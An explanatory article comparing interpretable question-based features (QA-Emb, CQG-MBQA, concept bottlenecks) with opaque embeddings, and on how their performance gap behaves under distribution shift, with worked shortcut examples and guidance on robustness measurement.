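# Question-based features and opaque embeddings under distribution shift: how the performance gap changes

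## What are question features and opaque embeddings, and how far apart are they on familiar data?

A model that predicts something from a text or an image needs the input as a list of numbers. Two common choices are question features and opaque embeddings. A *question feature* is a number that records the answer to a natural-language question about the input, or the input's score on a rating rubric, so a person can tell what it means. The full list of questions is the *question set*. An *opaque embedding* is a dense vector from a neural network whose individual dimensions have no stated meaning.

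Take the sentence "My sister rang from Boston at three in the morning." Five yes/no questions turn it into five numbers:

| Question | Answer | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence reference a specific time or date? | yes | 1 |
| Does the sentence mention a specific location or place? | yes | 1 |
| Is the sentence a command? | no | 0 |
| Does the sentence include a conditional clause? | no | 0 |
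| Does the sentence include technical or specialized terminology? | no | 0 |

The question-based representation is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Anyone with the list of questions can see what each position means and dispute an answer. BERT, a widely used language network from 2018, turns the same sentence into 768 numbers, which might begin 0.42, −0.17, 0.08 (invented values), and there is no list to show what each number means.

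The *answerer* is the model or person that answers the questions for each input; in recent work it is usually a large language model. A *readout* then makes a prediction from the answers. It is a simple model, usually a linear one that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products. A *linear probe* is a linear readout on a frozen embedding, which means the network's own weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning also trains the network's weights, so the embedding adapts to the task. A fine-tuned network usually performs better than a linear probe on familiar data, so the performance gap between questions and embeddings depends on which of the two a study uses.

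For images, the closest equivalent to a question set is the *concept bottleneck model*. It first predicts named concepts, such as whether a bird's wing is black or its beak is hooked, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Its answerer is typically a network trained on images with concept labels. Many such models pass on a graded score instead of a yes or no, and this score can contain information about the label or the input beyond what the concept means, which is called *leakage*. For example, the difference between 0.83 and 0.79 for "black wing" may encode something about the species or the background.

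### QA-Emb: from a list of questions to a prediction

The five questions above come from a list used to predict brain activity in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024). Three people had listened to more than 20 hours of narrative podcasts while a scanner recorded fMRI responses, a measure of local blood flow, at about 100,000 small regions of the brain (voxels). Embeddings from language models are comparatively good at predicting those responses from the words the person was hearing. But neuroscientists want to know which property of language a region responds to, and they can't learn that from a large weight on dimension 412 of an embedding.

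Their method, QA-Emb, has four steps.

1. GPT-4 proposes the questions. Benara and colleagues wrote six prompts, some of them general, one that called on the neuroscience literature and one that included sentences from the stories. This produced 674 questions.
2. Two small open language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, answer every question for every stretch of ten words, and the method averages their answers.
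3. Elastic net, a form of regression that pushes the weights of redundant or useless features to exactly zero, prunes the list.
4. A ridge regression, which is a linear model with a penalty on large weights, predicts the brain responses from the questions that remain.

Written as an optimisation problem, the aim is to find the question set Q that minimises

min over θ of Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − θᵀv_Q(xᵢ)‖ + λ‖θ‖

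where v_Q(xᵢ) is the vector of answers for text xᵢ, yᵢ the measured response, θ the weights of the readout and λ the strength of the penalty. The inner minimum is routine. The outer one runs over all possible yes/no questions, which nobody can search, and so a language model's suggestions stand in for the search.

With question features, the average correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.116 on two stories that weren't used to train the readout. That was 26% higher than with Eng1000, an interpretable representation that neuroscientists developed for this task, whose 985 features each record how often words occur together with one particular word. It was also 5% higher than with BERT, an older opaque embedding, and 7% lower than with the best embedding from the newer LLaMA family. All of these used the same kind of linear readout on frozen features, so the type of readout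 doesn't explain the differences.

With only 29 questions, the pruned model reached a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for Eng1000 with all its features. Both figures are for one of the three listeners. The full question set reached about 0.14 for that listener, so pruning lost some accuracy. The 29 questions fit on a page, but two are nearly the same. One is about whether the sentence "mentions" a specific place and the other is about whether it "references" one, and the readout gives them almost equal weight.

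Benara and colleagues tested the models that answer the questions on 54 yes/no classification data sets. Accuracy was fairly high on average but very low on some questions. The worst was "Is the input about math research?", where accuracy was close to chance (50%). The negative examples came from other quantitative fields and were full of numbers and notation, and the models answered yes to most of them. The fMRI questions were easier because they concerned ten words at a time, while the test texts averaged more than 50 words.

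Wrong answers also reduced prediction accuracy only slightly. The same team trained one small network to imitate the language model's answers to all 674 questions in a single pass. Its answers matched the language model's 88.5% of the time, yet the brain predictions barely changed (a correlation of 0.111 with yes/no outputs and 0.113 with probabilities, against 0.114 for the original). Each predicted time point draws on many questions and many stretches of text, so single errors tend to have little effect on the prediction, though they can still mislead someone interpreting a single feature.

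### CQG-MBQA: questions for texts of any kind

QA-Emb needs prompts written for its task. In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted one question set for all texts. They objected that questions generated from a task description and a few examples tend to be generic, so too many texts get a yes and the answers do little to distinguish them.

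Their remedy is to generate questions by contrast. An existing dense model, AnglE, embeds a large and varied corpus, and a clustering algorithm divides the texts into 5,000 groups. For each group, a language model is given texts from inside it, from neighbouring groups (hard negatives) and from elsewhere (easy negatives), and is asked to write questions whose answer is yes only for the texts inside. In the paper's toy example, one group contains whales and dolphins. "Does it live in water?" is a poor question because the answer is also yes for sharks and rays, but a question about echolocation separates the group from the rest. The language model then answers each candidate question on fresh texts, and the question's quality is the share of yes answers inside the group minus the share outside. Removing weak and near-duplicate questions left 9,614.

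Sun and colleagues estimate that answering that many questions with a language model would cost $244,551 for a collection of 8.8 million articles, even with a cheap model and 20 questions per prompt. They therefore trained a small classifier for each question on the language model's answers for about 1,000 texts, using only the frozen AnglE embedding of each text as input. This reduces the cost to about $41. The classifiers match the language model's answers 96% of the time, though this figure probably makes them look somewhat better than they are, because the method favours questions whose answer is "no" for most texts.

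The answerer in CQG-MBQA computes every question feature from an opaque AnglE embedding, so the answers cannot contain any information about the text that AnglE has lost. The difference in score between the embedding and the question features is therefore a fairly direct measure of the information lost in converting a dense vector into answers to a list of questions.

### The size of the gap

The *gap* is the opaque model's score minus the question-based model's score on the same test data, so a negative gap means the question-based model did better. For classification, the score is often accuracy or AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). The general benchmarks for text embeddings use other measures, given here on a scale to 100. Semantic textual similarity (STS) is the rank correlation between human ratings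 of how alike two sentences are and the similarity of their vectors. Retrieval scores are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Clustering scores measure how well automatic groups match the true categories. Gaps on different measures are not directly comparable.

Two later systems help show where the gap comes from. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) applied contrastive generation at four levels, from 40 broad clusters down to nearly 5,000 narrow ones, and linked each specific question to a broader one that it implies. They did this mainly to reduce the number of questions a reader must go through to learn why two sentences count as similar. With CQG-MBQA, an average pair of sentences shares 449 yes answers.

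*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) uses "anchor texts" instead of questions. It samples up to 500 of them from a corpus, choosing texts that are far apart, and each dimension of the embedding is the input's similarity to one anchor. A person can read the anchors, but "0.69 similar to this paper title about antennas" is vaguer than a yes answer to a question, and Wang and colleagues concede that they gave up some interpretability for performance.

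All the readable systems in the table below start from AnglE embeddings. The LDIR row comes from Wang and colleagues, and the other rows come from Oda and colleagues. Retrieval scores are averages over the six data sets that both teams used.

| Representation | Dimensions | STS | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE (dense) | 1,024 | 85.93 | 56.19 | 42.11 |
| Sentence-BERT, newer version (dense) | 768 | 80.02 | 48.31 | 38.87 |
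| LDIR (anchor texts) | 500 | 82.82 | 46.68 | 38.67 |
| Hierarchical questions, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.27 | 31.62 | 38.04 |
| Hierarchical questions, level 2 | 861 | 74.28 | 16.71 | 32.61 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.60 | 29.97 | 35.48 |

The two large question sets score lower than AnglE by about 7 to 8 points on similarity, 4 to 7 on clustering and 25 on retrieval. (Sun and colleagues included a seventh retrieval set in their average, which gives a similar gap, 32.78 against 59.80.) Small differences between question sets deserve little weight. When Oda and colleagues rebuilt CQG-MBQA with 16,419 questions, it scored 79.28 on similarity, 1.7 points above the original and level with their own system.

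The choice of embedding model for the comparison matters at least as much. Sentence-BERT, an older dense model, beats the hierarchical questions by less than a point on both similarity and clustering. Plain BERT vectors, which were not trained for sentence similarity, score 54.81 on STS, below every question set mentioned so far. An abstract can therefore correctly describe question features as "comparable to black-box models" even when they score eight points below the best of those models.

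Retrieval is probably so much worse because relevance often depends on a detail, such as a drug, a name or a particular regulation, that no question in a general set covers. The hierarchy supports this explanation, since going from 13,914 questions to 861 lowers the similarity score by 5 points but nearly halves the retrieval score. BM25, a classic ranking formula that only matches words, reaches 43.23 on the same retrieval sets, well ahead of the questions. It is also perfectly readable, so readability itself doesn't explain the questions' low score. BM25 uses the text's own words, which preserve details that a few thousand questions miss.

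Some of the loss comes from the yes/no format. When Wang and colleagues made LDIR's similarities binary, setting the 25 highest for each text to one and the rest to zero, the STS score fell from 82.82 to 75.87 with the same anchors. This rounding is crude, but the drop suggests that graded answers would recover part of the gap.

These benchmarks also compare raw vectors without a trained readout, so an irrelevant question counts as much as a useful one. In a small clustering experiment, Benara and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 25 questions for each of four data sets and pooled all 100. GPT-4 then picked the questions relevant to each data set, about 26 on average. Using only those questions doubled the separation between classes, from 0.095 to 0.191. A trained readout does this sort of weighting itself, which may partly explain why the brain-prediction gap was only 7% while the benchmark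 gaps are larger.

### Where readable features keep up

The gap can close with a trained readout and a well-chosen task. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate the abstracts of scientific articles for properties such as rigour, novelty and replicability, then used the ratings to predict citation rates and the grades of an expert jury. They report performance similar to that of SciBERT, a 768-dimensional embedding trained on scientific text, with far fewer features (62 in the version where people chose the criteria). The embedding is frozen and the classifiers are standard, so the gap between the two kinds of features really is near zero here. The similarity between the criteria and what a jury considers when grading helps.

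Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, refine the questions over 15 rounds of trial and error. A language model proposes ten yes/no features and answers them for each text, and a logistic regression predicts the class from the answers. The language model then receives a report on which classes the regression confused and which features it didn't need, and proposes replacements. The baselines were a logistic regression on word frequencies (TF-IDF), the same method with a single round of questions, and a language model that classifies each text directly. They did not include a dense embedding, so the study doesn't directly measure the gap between question features and opaque embeddings.

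| Test accuracy (%) | Word frequencies | One round of questions | Evolved questions | Direct classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotions in comments | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |
| Average | 57.9 | 60.9 | 63.8 | 59.7 |

The evolved questions have the best average, but their lead over direct classification comes from the credit data, which are tables of figures written out as text. On those data, the language model labelled 81% of applicants as risky when half of them were. On the two ordinary text tasks, direct classification averages about 64% and the evolved questions about 61%. Each data set also has only 500 texts, with a fifth held out for testing, so chance alone can move a single accuracy by about five points. The results therefore support only the modest claim that ten readable features can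 match or beat reasonable baselines when the label depends on things a short list of questions can cover.

### Familiar and changed data

Test data are *in-distribution* (ID) when they are drawn the same way as the training data, for instance by setting aside a random fifth of one collection, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when they are drawn differently. The credit and emotion results above are strictly ID. The brain predictions are nearly ID, since the stories are new but the listeners and scanner are the same. The embedding benchmarks are familiar in a looser sense, because they are standard data sets of the kind general-purpose embeddings are designed for.

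Data can change in several ways, and the difference matters for what a question set can be expected to do.

One possibility is that a shortcut breaks. A *shortcut* is a signal that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data where people use the model, while a *stable signal* has the same relation to the label in both. Suppose most of the positive product reviews in a training set come from a website that adds a star symbol to every text. The star is a shortcut, and the praise is a stable signal. In later data the star may disappear. A *reversed-shortcut test* is harsher because the shortcut predicts the wrong label. The star now appears on the negative reviews, so a model that relies on it will do worse than guessing.

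The source or domain can also change, for example from kitchenware reviews to film reviews, or from one hospital's notes to another's. The label means the same thing, but vocabulary, length and subject matter differ. The answerer has to apply the old questions to unfamiliar text, and the embedding network has to represent that text.

Finally, the relation between the answers and the label can change, so that P(y | a), the probability of a label y given the answers a, is no longer what it was in training. For example, one jury might give its best grades to articles that a rater would mark as novel, while the next jury cares more about replicability. Even if the abstracts were identical and every answer were correct, the readout would still be wrong, because its weights encode the first jury's preferences. A move to a new hospital can easily cause all of these changes at once.

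## Why would the gap change when the data change, and how should it be measured?

The gap can grow or shrink when the data change because it has several sources. An embedding readout can beat a question-based model by using stable signals that the questions miss, or by using shortcuts. Some of the difference may also come from errors, either wrong answers to the questions or badly fitted weights. Only the stable signals are sure to stay useful on new data, and errors can grow in either model.

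Four scores on the same test set separate these parts:

- *embedding*: the embedding readout as trained
- *stable*: the best readout that uses only the stable signals in the embedding
- *asked*: the best readout on correct answers to the questions
- *questions*: the question-based model as trained

The gap is then

embedding − questions = (stable − asked) + (embedding − stable) + (asked − questions)

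The first bracket is what the questions miss. The second is what the shortcuts contribute, which is negative when they mislead, and it also includes the effect of any fitting errors in the embedding readout. The third is the performance lost to wrong answers and badly fitted weights in the question-based model. The equation holds for any test set, but a study that reports only the gap, which is the left-hand side, leaves the three brackets unknown. The equation also assumes that the questions are about stable signals, though an answerer can pick up shortcuts too.

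### A gap that shrinks and then reverses

Suppose a model uses three signals to decide whether a product review is positive, and half of the reviews are. The answer to the question "Does the reviewer recommend the product?" is right 75% of the time. The tone of the writing, which no question covers, is right 80% of the time. The website's star symbol, the shortcut described earlier, is right 90% of the time in the training data. Its accuracy can change when the data change, while the accuracy of the other two signals stays the same. Given the label, the three signals are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely.

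The question-based model uses only the answer, so it scores 75.0% wherever the first two signals keep their meaning. The embedding contains all three signals. If the signals are independent, the best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives 1.10 for the answer, 1.39 for the tone and 2.20 for the star. The star has the largest weight, but the other two together (2.48) outweigh it, so the readout works like a majority vote.

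The answer and the tone are both right in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of reviews, and the vote is then right regardless of the star. Exactly one of them is right in 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 35% of reviews, and the vote is then right only if the star is right. If s is the share of reviews in which the star is right, the vote's accuracy is 0.60 + 0.35s.

| How often the star is right | Embedding | Questions | Gap | Missed by the questions | Due to the star |
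|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 91.5% | 75.0% | +16.5 | +5.0 | +11.5 |
| 50% (uninformative) | 77.5% | 75.0% | +2.5 | +5.0 | −2.5 |
| 10% (reversed) | 63.5% | 75.0% | −11.5 | +5.0 | −16.5 |

The fifth column comes from a readout that uses only the answer and the tone. It scores 80%, because following the tone is the best it can do when the two disagree. The questions therefore lower accuracy by 5 points in every row. The ID gap is more than three times this loss, the gap with an uninformative star is half of it, and the gap with a reversed star has the wrong sign. An OOD gap would equal the true loss only if the star were right 57% of the time.

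One can measure the 5 points by refitting the embedding readout on balanced data, in which the star is right as often as it is wrong. The star's best weight is then ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the readout uses only the two stable signals and scores 80%. Retraining on balanced data is also a remedy for shortcuts, but here it is used only to measure the loss. This is difficult in practice because one has to know what the shortcut is before balancing it.

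Removing signals one at a time from the ID model gives a different number. Without the tone, the training-data readout would follow the star and score 90%, so the tone seems to be worth only 1.5 points. The star largely makes up for the missing tone. The loss also depends on the measure. In AUROC, the two stable signals reach 0.88 and the answer alone 0.75, a loss of 13 points, because AUROC, unlike accuracy, improves when a model ranks the reviews on which both signals agree above those on which they conflict.

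Real experiments can imitate the 80% reference with an *oracle*, a model given only the stable signal. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) does this with ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training. The oracle gets the digits in grey. With 500 training images, the oracle reached 82.0% accuracy on changed data, while a model trained in the ordinary way on coloured digits reached 69.0%. With 2,000 images, the figures were 93.0% and 90.0%. In this set-up, more training data reduced the accuracy lost to the shortcut from 13 points to 3. More data would not help in the review example, because the readout's weights are already optimal for data in which the star is predictive. The models in the ColoredMNIST experiment are trained networks, not readouts on a frozen embedding.

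Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, simulated a linear model with two stable features and three shortcuts. One version could use only the stable features and the other could use all five. On familiar data, either version could have the lower error, depending on the settings. When they broke the shortcuts by adding noise, the version with all five features consistently degraded more. The direction of this effect agrees with the table, but its size doesn't carry over to ordinary readouts, because the simulation trained both versions to withstand small worst-case changes to the input, which can itself increase reliance on shortcuts.

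The table also suggests testing at more than one strength of shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage under one degree of shift can disappear under a slightly stronger shift of the same kind. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests sound recordings at more than one strength. Accuracy falls when background noise no longer matches the class, and falls further when the background more often matches a different class. A study that tested only one of those conditions would not show how quickly accuracy falls as the shift gets stronger.

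### A gap that opens

The ID gap can also understate what the questions miss. Suppose that in training, the answer to a question always agrees with a second signal that no question covers, and both are right 90% of the time. The question-based model scores 90%. The embedding-based model has access to both signals but gains nothing from the second, so it also scores 90%. The gap is 0, and a researcher could easily conclude that the questions capture everything, even though they miss the second signal.

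On new data, the question answer is right only 60% of the time. Perhaps the answerer misreads an unfamiliar style, or the property in the question no longer goes with the label. The other signal stays at 90%, and the two are now independent given the label. An embedding readout that weighs both equally and guesses when they disagree is right in

0.60 × 0.90 + ½ × (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.54 + 0.21 = 75%

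of cases. The question-based model is right in 60%. The gap has gone from 0 to +15 points, so the ID gap understated the loss. The OOD gap understates it as well. A readout refitted on the new data would follow the signal that still works and score 90%, so here the questions miss 30 points.

The 75% figure assumes equal weights, but the training data do not determine the weights, because two signals that always agree give the same predictions in training however the weight is divided between them. A readout with all its weight on the question answer would fall to 60%, and one with all its weight on the other signal would stay at 90%. A ridge penalty divides the weight evenly if both signals have the same scale, but a signal in an embedding may be spread over many dimensions at an uneven scale. A forum post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, reports from small experiments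 that classifiers trained on two agreeing features usually use the "stronger" one, and that strength depends on the type of classifier. Redundancy in an embedding therefore offers some protection when a question fails, but nobody can tell how much from the ID score.

The examples show that ID results alone cannot establish the true loss. The first has a true loss of 5 points despite an ID gap of 16.5, while the second loses 30 points on the new data with no ID gap at all.

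### Fitting errors and the length of the list

The weights in both examples are those that unlimited training data would give, so they contain no fitting errors. With limited data, a short list of questions has an advantage because its readout has few weights to estimate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) calculated the size of this advantage for linear regression in *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

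In their model, the input x has d dimensions and follows a normal distribution. Each of k concepts is a linear function of the input plus noise with variance σ_C². The target y is a linear function of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². The standard model regresses y on x directly. The bottleneck model first regresses the concepts on x and then, separately, y on the true concepts, and chains the two. The *excess error* of a model is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible prediction from x. As the number of training points n grows,

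excess error of the bottleneck / excess error of the standard model ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

This is because the standard model estimates d weights from a target that contains both the concept noise and the noise in y. The bottleneck also estimates d weights for each concept, but from targets that contain only the concept noise. The noise in y affects only the second step, where the bottleneck estimates k weights.

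With k = 20, d = 1,000, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is (0.02 + 0.1)/1.1, or about 0.11, so the bottleneck has at most about a ninth of the standard model's excess error. With 10,000 training points, the excess error is about 0.013 for the bottleneck and 0.122 for the standard model, both small compared with the unavoidable error of 1.1 that the two models share. If the noise is mostly in the concepts instead (σ_C² = 1 and σ_Y² = 0.1), the bound rises to 0.91 and the bottleneck's advantage nearly disappears.

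The bound covers sampling error but not a change in the data, because Koh and colleagues assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. They also assume that the target depends on the input only through the concepts. In terms of the decomposition, no relevant information is missing from the questions and there are no shortcuts, so only fitting errors remain, and both excess errors go to zero as n grows. The comparison also slightly favors the bottleneck, because each of its two regressions gets its own n training points.

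In Koh and colleagues' image experiments, a bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the knee x-ray data performed about as well as a standard network trained on all of it. On bird photographs, the bottlenecks that learned the concepts separately had no such advantage. The opaque model was a fine-tuned network in both cases. Studies of the gap therefore have to keep the training set the same size, because a gap that narrows from one comparison to the next may reflect a smaller training set rather than the shift. Koh and colleagues also do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

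### Drops, gaps and the expected score

A *drop* is a model's ID score minus its OOD score. The change in the gap is the difference between two drops:

OOD gap − ID gap = drop of the question-based model − drop of the embedding

In the review example with an uninformative star, the change in the gap is 0 − 14 = −14 points. In the second example, it is 30 − 15 = +15. This measure removes the effect of anything that makes the new data equally harder for both models, such as ambiguous labels, so it is more informative than either drop alone. But a change of −14 can mean that the questions lost nothing and the embedding lost 14 points, or that the questions lost 20 and the embedding lost 34. A study should therefore report all four scores.

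A small drop in accuracy may reflect a low starting score rather than robustness. A two-way classifier with an ID accuracy of 55% can lose only 5 points before it reaches chance, and a model that guesses has no drop. Question-based models often start with the lower ID score, so they tend to have smaller drops even if they are no more robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two models. One falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%, so the second has the larger drop but is still more accurate on the new data.

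Their answer is to ask what OOD score a model *should* have, given its ID score. They evaluated 204 image classifiers in 213 test settings and found that, among models without any special treatment for robustness, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy closely when the new images came from a different collection. A line fitted to those ordinary models gives an expected OOD accuracy β(x) for each ID accuracy x. *Effective robustness* is what a model achieves beyond that:

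ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

If ordinary models that score 80% on familiar data typically score 68% on the new data, and those that score 90% typically score 78% (invented values), then the first model in the example has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −2 points.

High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful. Taori and colleagues also measured *relative robustness*, the OOD accuracy of a model minus that of the same model without the robustness treatment. On one test with video frames, models trained against worst-case perturbations had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but for a common type of network the average relative robustness was −8.5 points. Those models did better than their low ID accuracy predicted, but were still less accurate than the same models without the treatment. When a question-based model replaces an embedding, its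 relative robustness is the OOD gap with the sign changed. If effective robustness and the OOD gap were both positive, the question-based model would be more accurate under shift than its ID score predicts, but still less accurate than the embedding.

### How far the line can be trusted

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested the relationship much more widely, training more than 3,000 models on several data sets. For each training set, they plotted the models' accuracies on ID and OOD test data against each other. Both axes used a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On many pairs of image data sets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, with R² values (the share of variance that the line explains) above 0.97 for most pairs. Logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods lay on the same line as deep networks. Changing the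 amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line.

When two models lie on the same line, the gap between them in percentage points can change even though neither is more robust than the other. Suppose an embedding has 95% ID accuracy, a question-based model has 85%, and the shift lowers both scores by 0.5 probit units. Their OOD accuracies are then about 87% and 70%, so the gap grows from 10 to 17 points. A shift that pushes both models towards chance can instead shrink the gap, again without any difference in robustness.

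A fairer comparison uses embedding readouts with the same ID score as the question-based model. In the experiments of Miller and colleagues, training on less data moved models along the line, so one way to get such readouts with little compute is to train them on smaller and smaller subsets until the ID scores match, and then compare OOD scores. This works only if the baseline follows a line under the shift in question, and the line can depend on which models are used to define it. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models with pretraining followed a different line from models without it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the usual measure "single-ID", because the expected score depends on one ID test set. A question-based model whose answerer is a language model has a very different training history from an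 embedding network, so a single ID test set may not be equally close to what each was trained on.

Under some shifts, ID and OOD accuracy have no clear linear relationship. On microscope images of breast tissue from different hospitals (a data set called Camelyon17), Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracy ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Differences in staining and imaging account for most of that shift. The spread remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs. An OOD score predicted from ID accuracy therefore means little on this data set, and a gap between one embedding and one question set could easily come from the particular embedding.

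The two papers with Salaudeen as first author question whether the line is evidence that shortcuts are rare. The argument for reading it that way is that a model that gained ID accuracy from shortcuts ought to lose OOD accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and shows that the line disappears when they hold. Most of the leading OOD data sets it audits still have the line. On this view, a data set with a clean line is good for computing expected scores but poor for detecting shortcuts.

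In the other paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched OOD test sets for subsets of a given size on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. On chest x-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. On a data set of online comments, the correlation was negative on a subset of about half the test texts. Such a search will tend to find some negative correlations, so the team tested the subsets on models not used in the search. The subsets were not just the hardest examples, for which the correlation was close to zero.

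An average can hide the same thing in the review example. Suppose half of the new reviews come from a site where the star is right 90% of the time and half from a site where it is right 10% of the time. The gap is +16.5 points on the first site and −11.5 on the second, so the average is +2.5. An uninformative star would also give a gap of +2.5, but neither site's gap is close to that.

### Do OOD scores reveal reliance on shortcuts?

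*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tests the common assumption that a model with a good OOD score must rely less on shortcuts. It does this for question answering, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a given passage. The study uses fine-tuned networks, not question features or frozen embeddings, but its result is relevant to any comparison that uses a second data set as the OOD test.

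The team ranked ten models trained on SQuAD, a standard collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, by two measures. The first was accuracy on five other question-answering data sets that earlier studies had used as OOD tests. The second was reliance on five known shortcuts, such as picking a phrase close to words from the question, or picking the first name of the right type (for instance, the first person in the passage when the question begins with "Who"). To measure reliance on a shortcut, they divided the SQuAD validation set into examples that the shortcut solves and examples that it doesn't, and calculated the share of its accuracy that each model loses on the second group.

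They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

| Data set used for ranking | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Reliance on shortcuts after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
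| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Scores on NaturalQuestions were almost unrelated to reliance on shortcuts, and scores on SearchQA were only weakly related. The in-distribution score was a much better guide to reliance than either. The choice of data set can change which model looks best. T5-Large came first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average reliance was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant of the ten models.

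Ten models make only 45 pairs, and reversing the order of one pair changes τ by about 0.04. The difference between NewsQA and the ID score is about one pair, so it means little. The difference between 0.70 and 0.09 is about fourteen pairs, which is harder to dismiss, though the ten models are not a random sample. Štefánik and colleagues concede that they could test only shortcuts that earlier research had found.

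The last column of the table helps to explain the failures. The team took RoBERTa-Large, which had relied least on shortcuts among the networks they trained themselves, trained it on each of the other data sets, and measured its reliance on the SQuAD shortcuts. That reliance was about five times as high after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA as after training on SQuAD. The same shortcuts evidently work in several of these data sets, so a shortcut can also raise a model's score on an OOD test. In the review example, if a new website also added the star to positive reviews, the gap would stay at +16.5 and the result would look like evidence that the embedding's advantage is robust.

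Shared shortcuts explain only part of this, because TriviaQA is the best of the six datasets for ranking models but one of the two worst for training them. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting makes the rankings from SearchQA and NaturalQuestions unreliable, since a model may score badly there just because it can't handle section markers.

Their way of measuring reliance also works well for question features. A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can divide even an ID test set into cases where it works and cases where it fails, and report the gap on each part. In the review example, the embedding scores 95% on the reviews where the star is right and 60% on those where it is wrong, while the questions score 75% on both. The reversal is visible before anyone collects new data. A researcher with no particular shortcut in mind has worse options. Some algorithms estimate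 OOD accuracy from unlabelled data, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that they fail on data sets whose subgroups combine labels with strongly correlated shortcuts, which are the cases that matter most here.

### Who chooses the model, and what counts as one observation

Researchers usually use ID validation data to choose a readout's settings, such as the strength of its penalty, the number of questions and when to stop training. In the review example, this method selects the readout that uses the star (91.5%) over the one that ignores it (80%), although the first is 16.5 points worse when the star reverses. Pruning a question set on ID data has the same weakness, because a question that records a shortcut will look valuable.

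Choosing the settings on the OOD test data avoids this but uses information that would not be available in deployment. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's observation that most of the gains from special robustness methods on ColoredMNIST vanish once researchers stop using the test data for selection. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method without a stated selection rule as incomplete. When they applied the same rules to every method, ordinary training did as well as the specialised alternatives. As a compromise, the clinical study reserves a separate domain for selection, where the shortcut's strength is between its strengths in training and test. Measuring the gap mainly requires using the same selection rule for both models. If a team revises its questions after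 looking at errors from the new hospital but leaves the embedding readout alone, the gap will shrink because only the questions were tuned to that hospital.

Pretraining also makes it harder to tell whether test data are new. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of an unseen test domain does not account for pretrained weights. The language model that answers the questions may have been trained on the supposedly new texts, and so may the embedding network. Often only the readout is certain not to have been trained on them.

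The last choice concerns uncertainty. The two test hospitals in the tissue data contribute 129,838 and 146,722 image patches. A confidence interval that treats patches as independent would put each hospital's accuracy within about 0.3 percentage points, but it would apply only to that hospital. For predicting accuracy at a new hospital, the data provide only two observations, one per test hospital, and the two hospitals differ. Salaudeen and colleagues searched for subsets on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy, and found one covering 40% of the patches from one hospital but only 25% from the other.

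A claim about new domains should therefore treat each domain as one observation. Both models should run on the same examples in each domain, so that each domain yields one gap, and the interval should come from the spread of those gaps. If four hospitals give gaps of +6, +2, −1 and −7 points, the average is 0 and the 95% interval runs from about −9 to +9, however many patients each hospital has. The report should also list the gap for each domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes ColoredMNIST tests in which models stay accurate in two domains where colour keeps its meaning and fail in a third where it reverses. An average over the three would make that failure look like a moderate decline.

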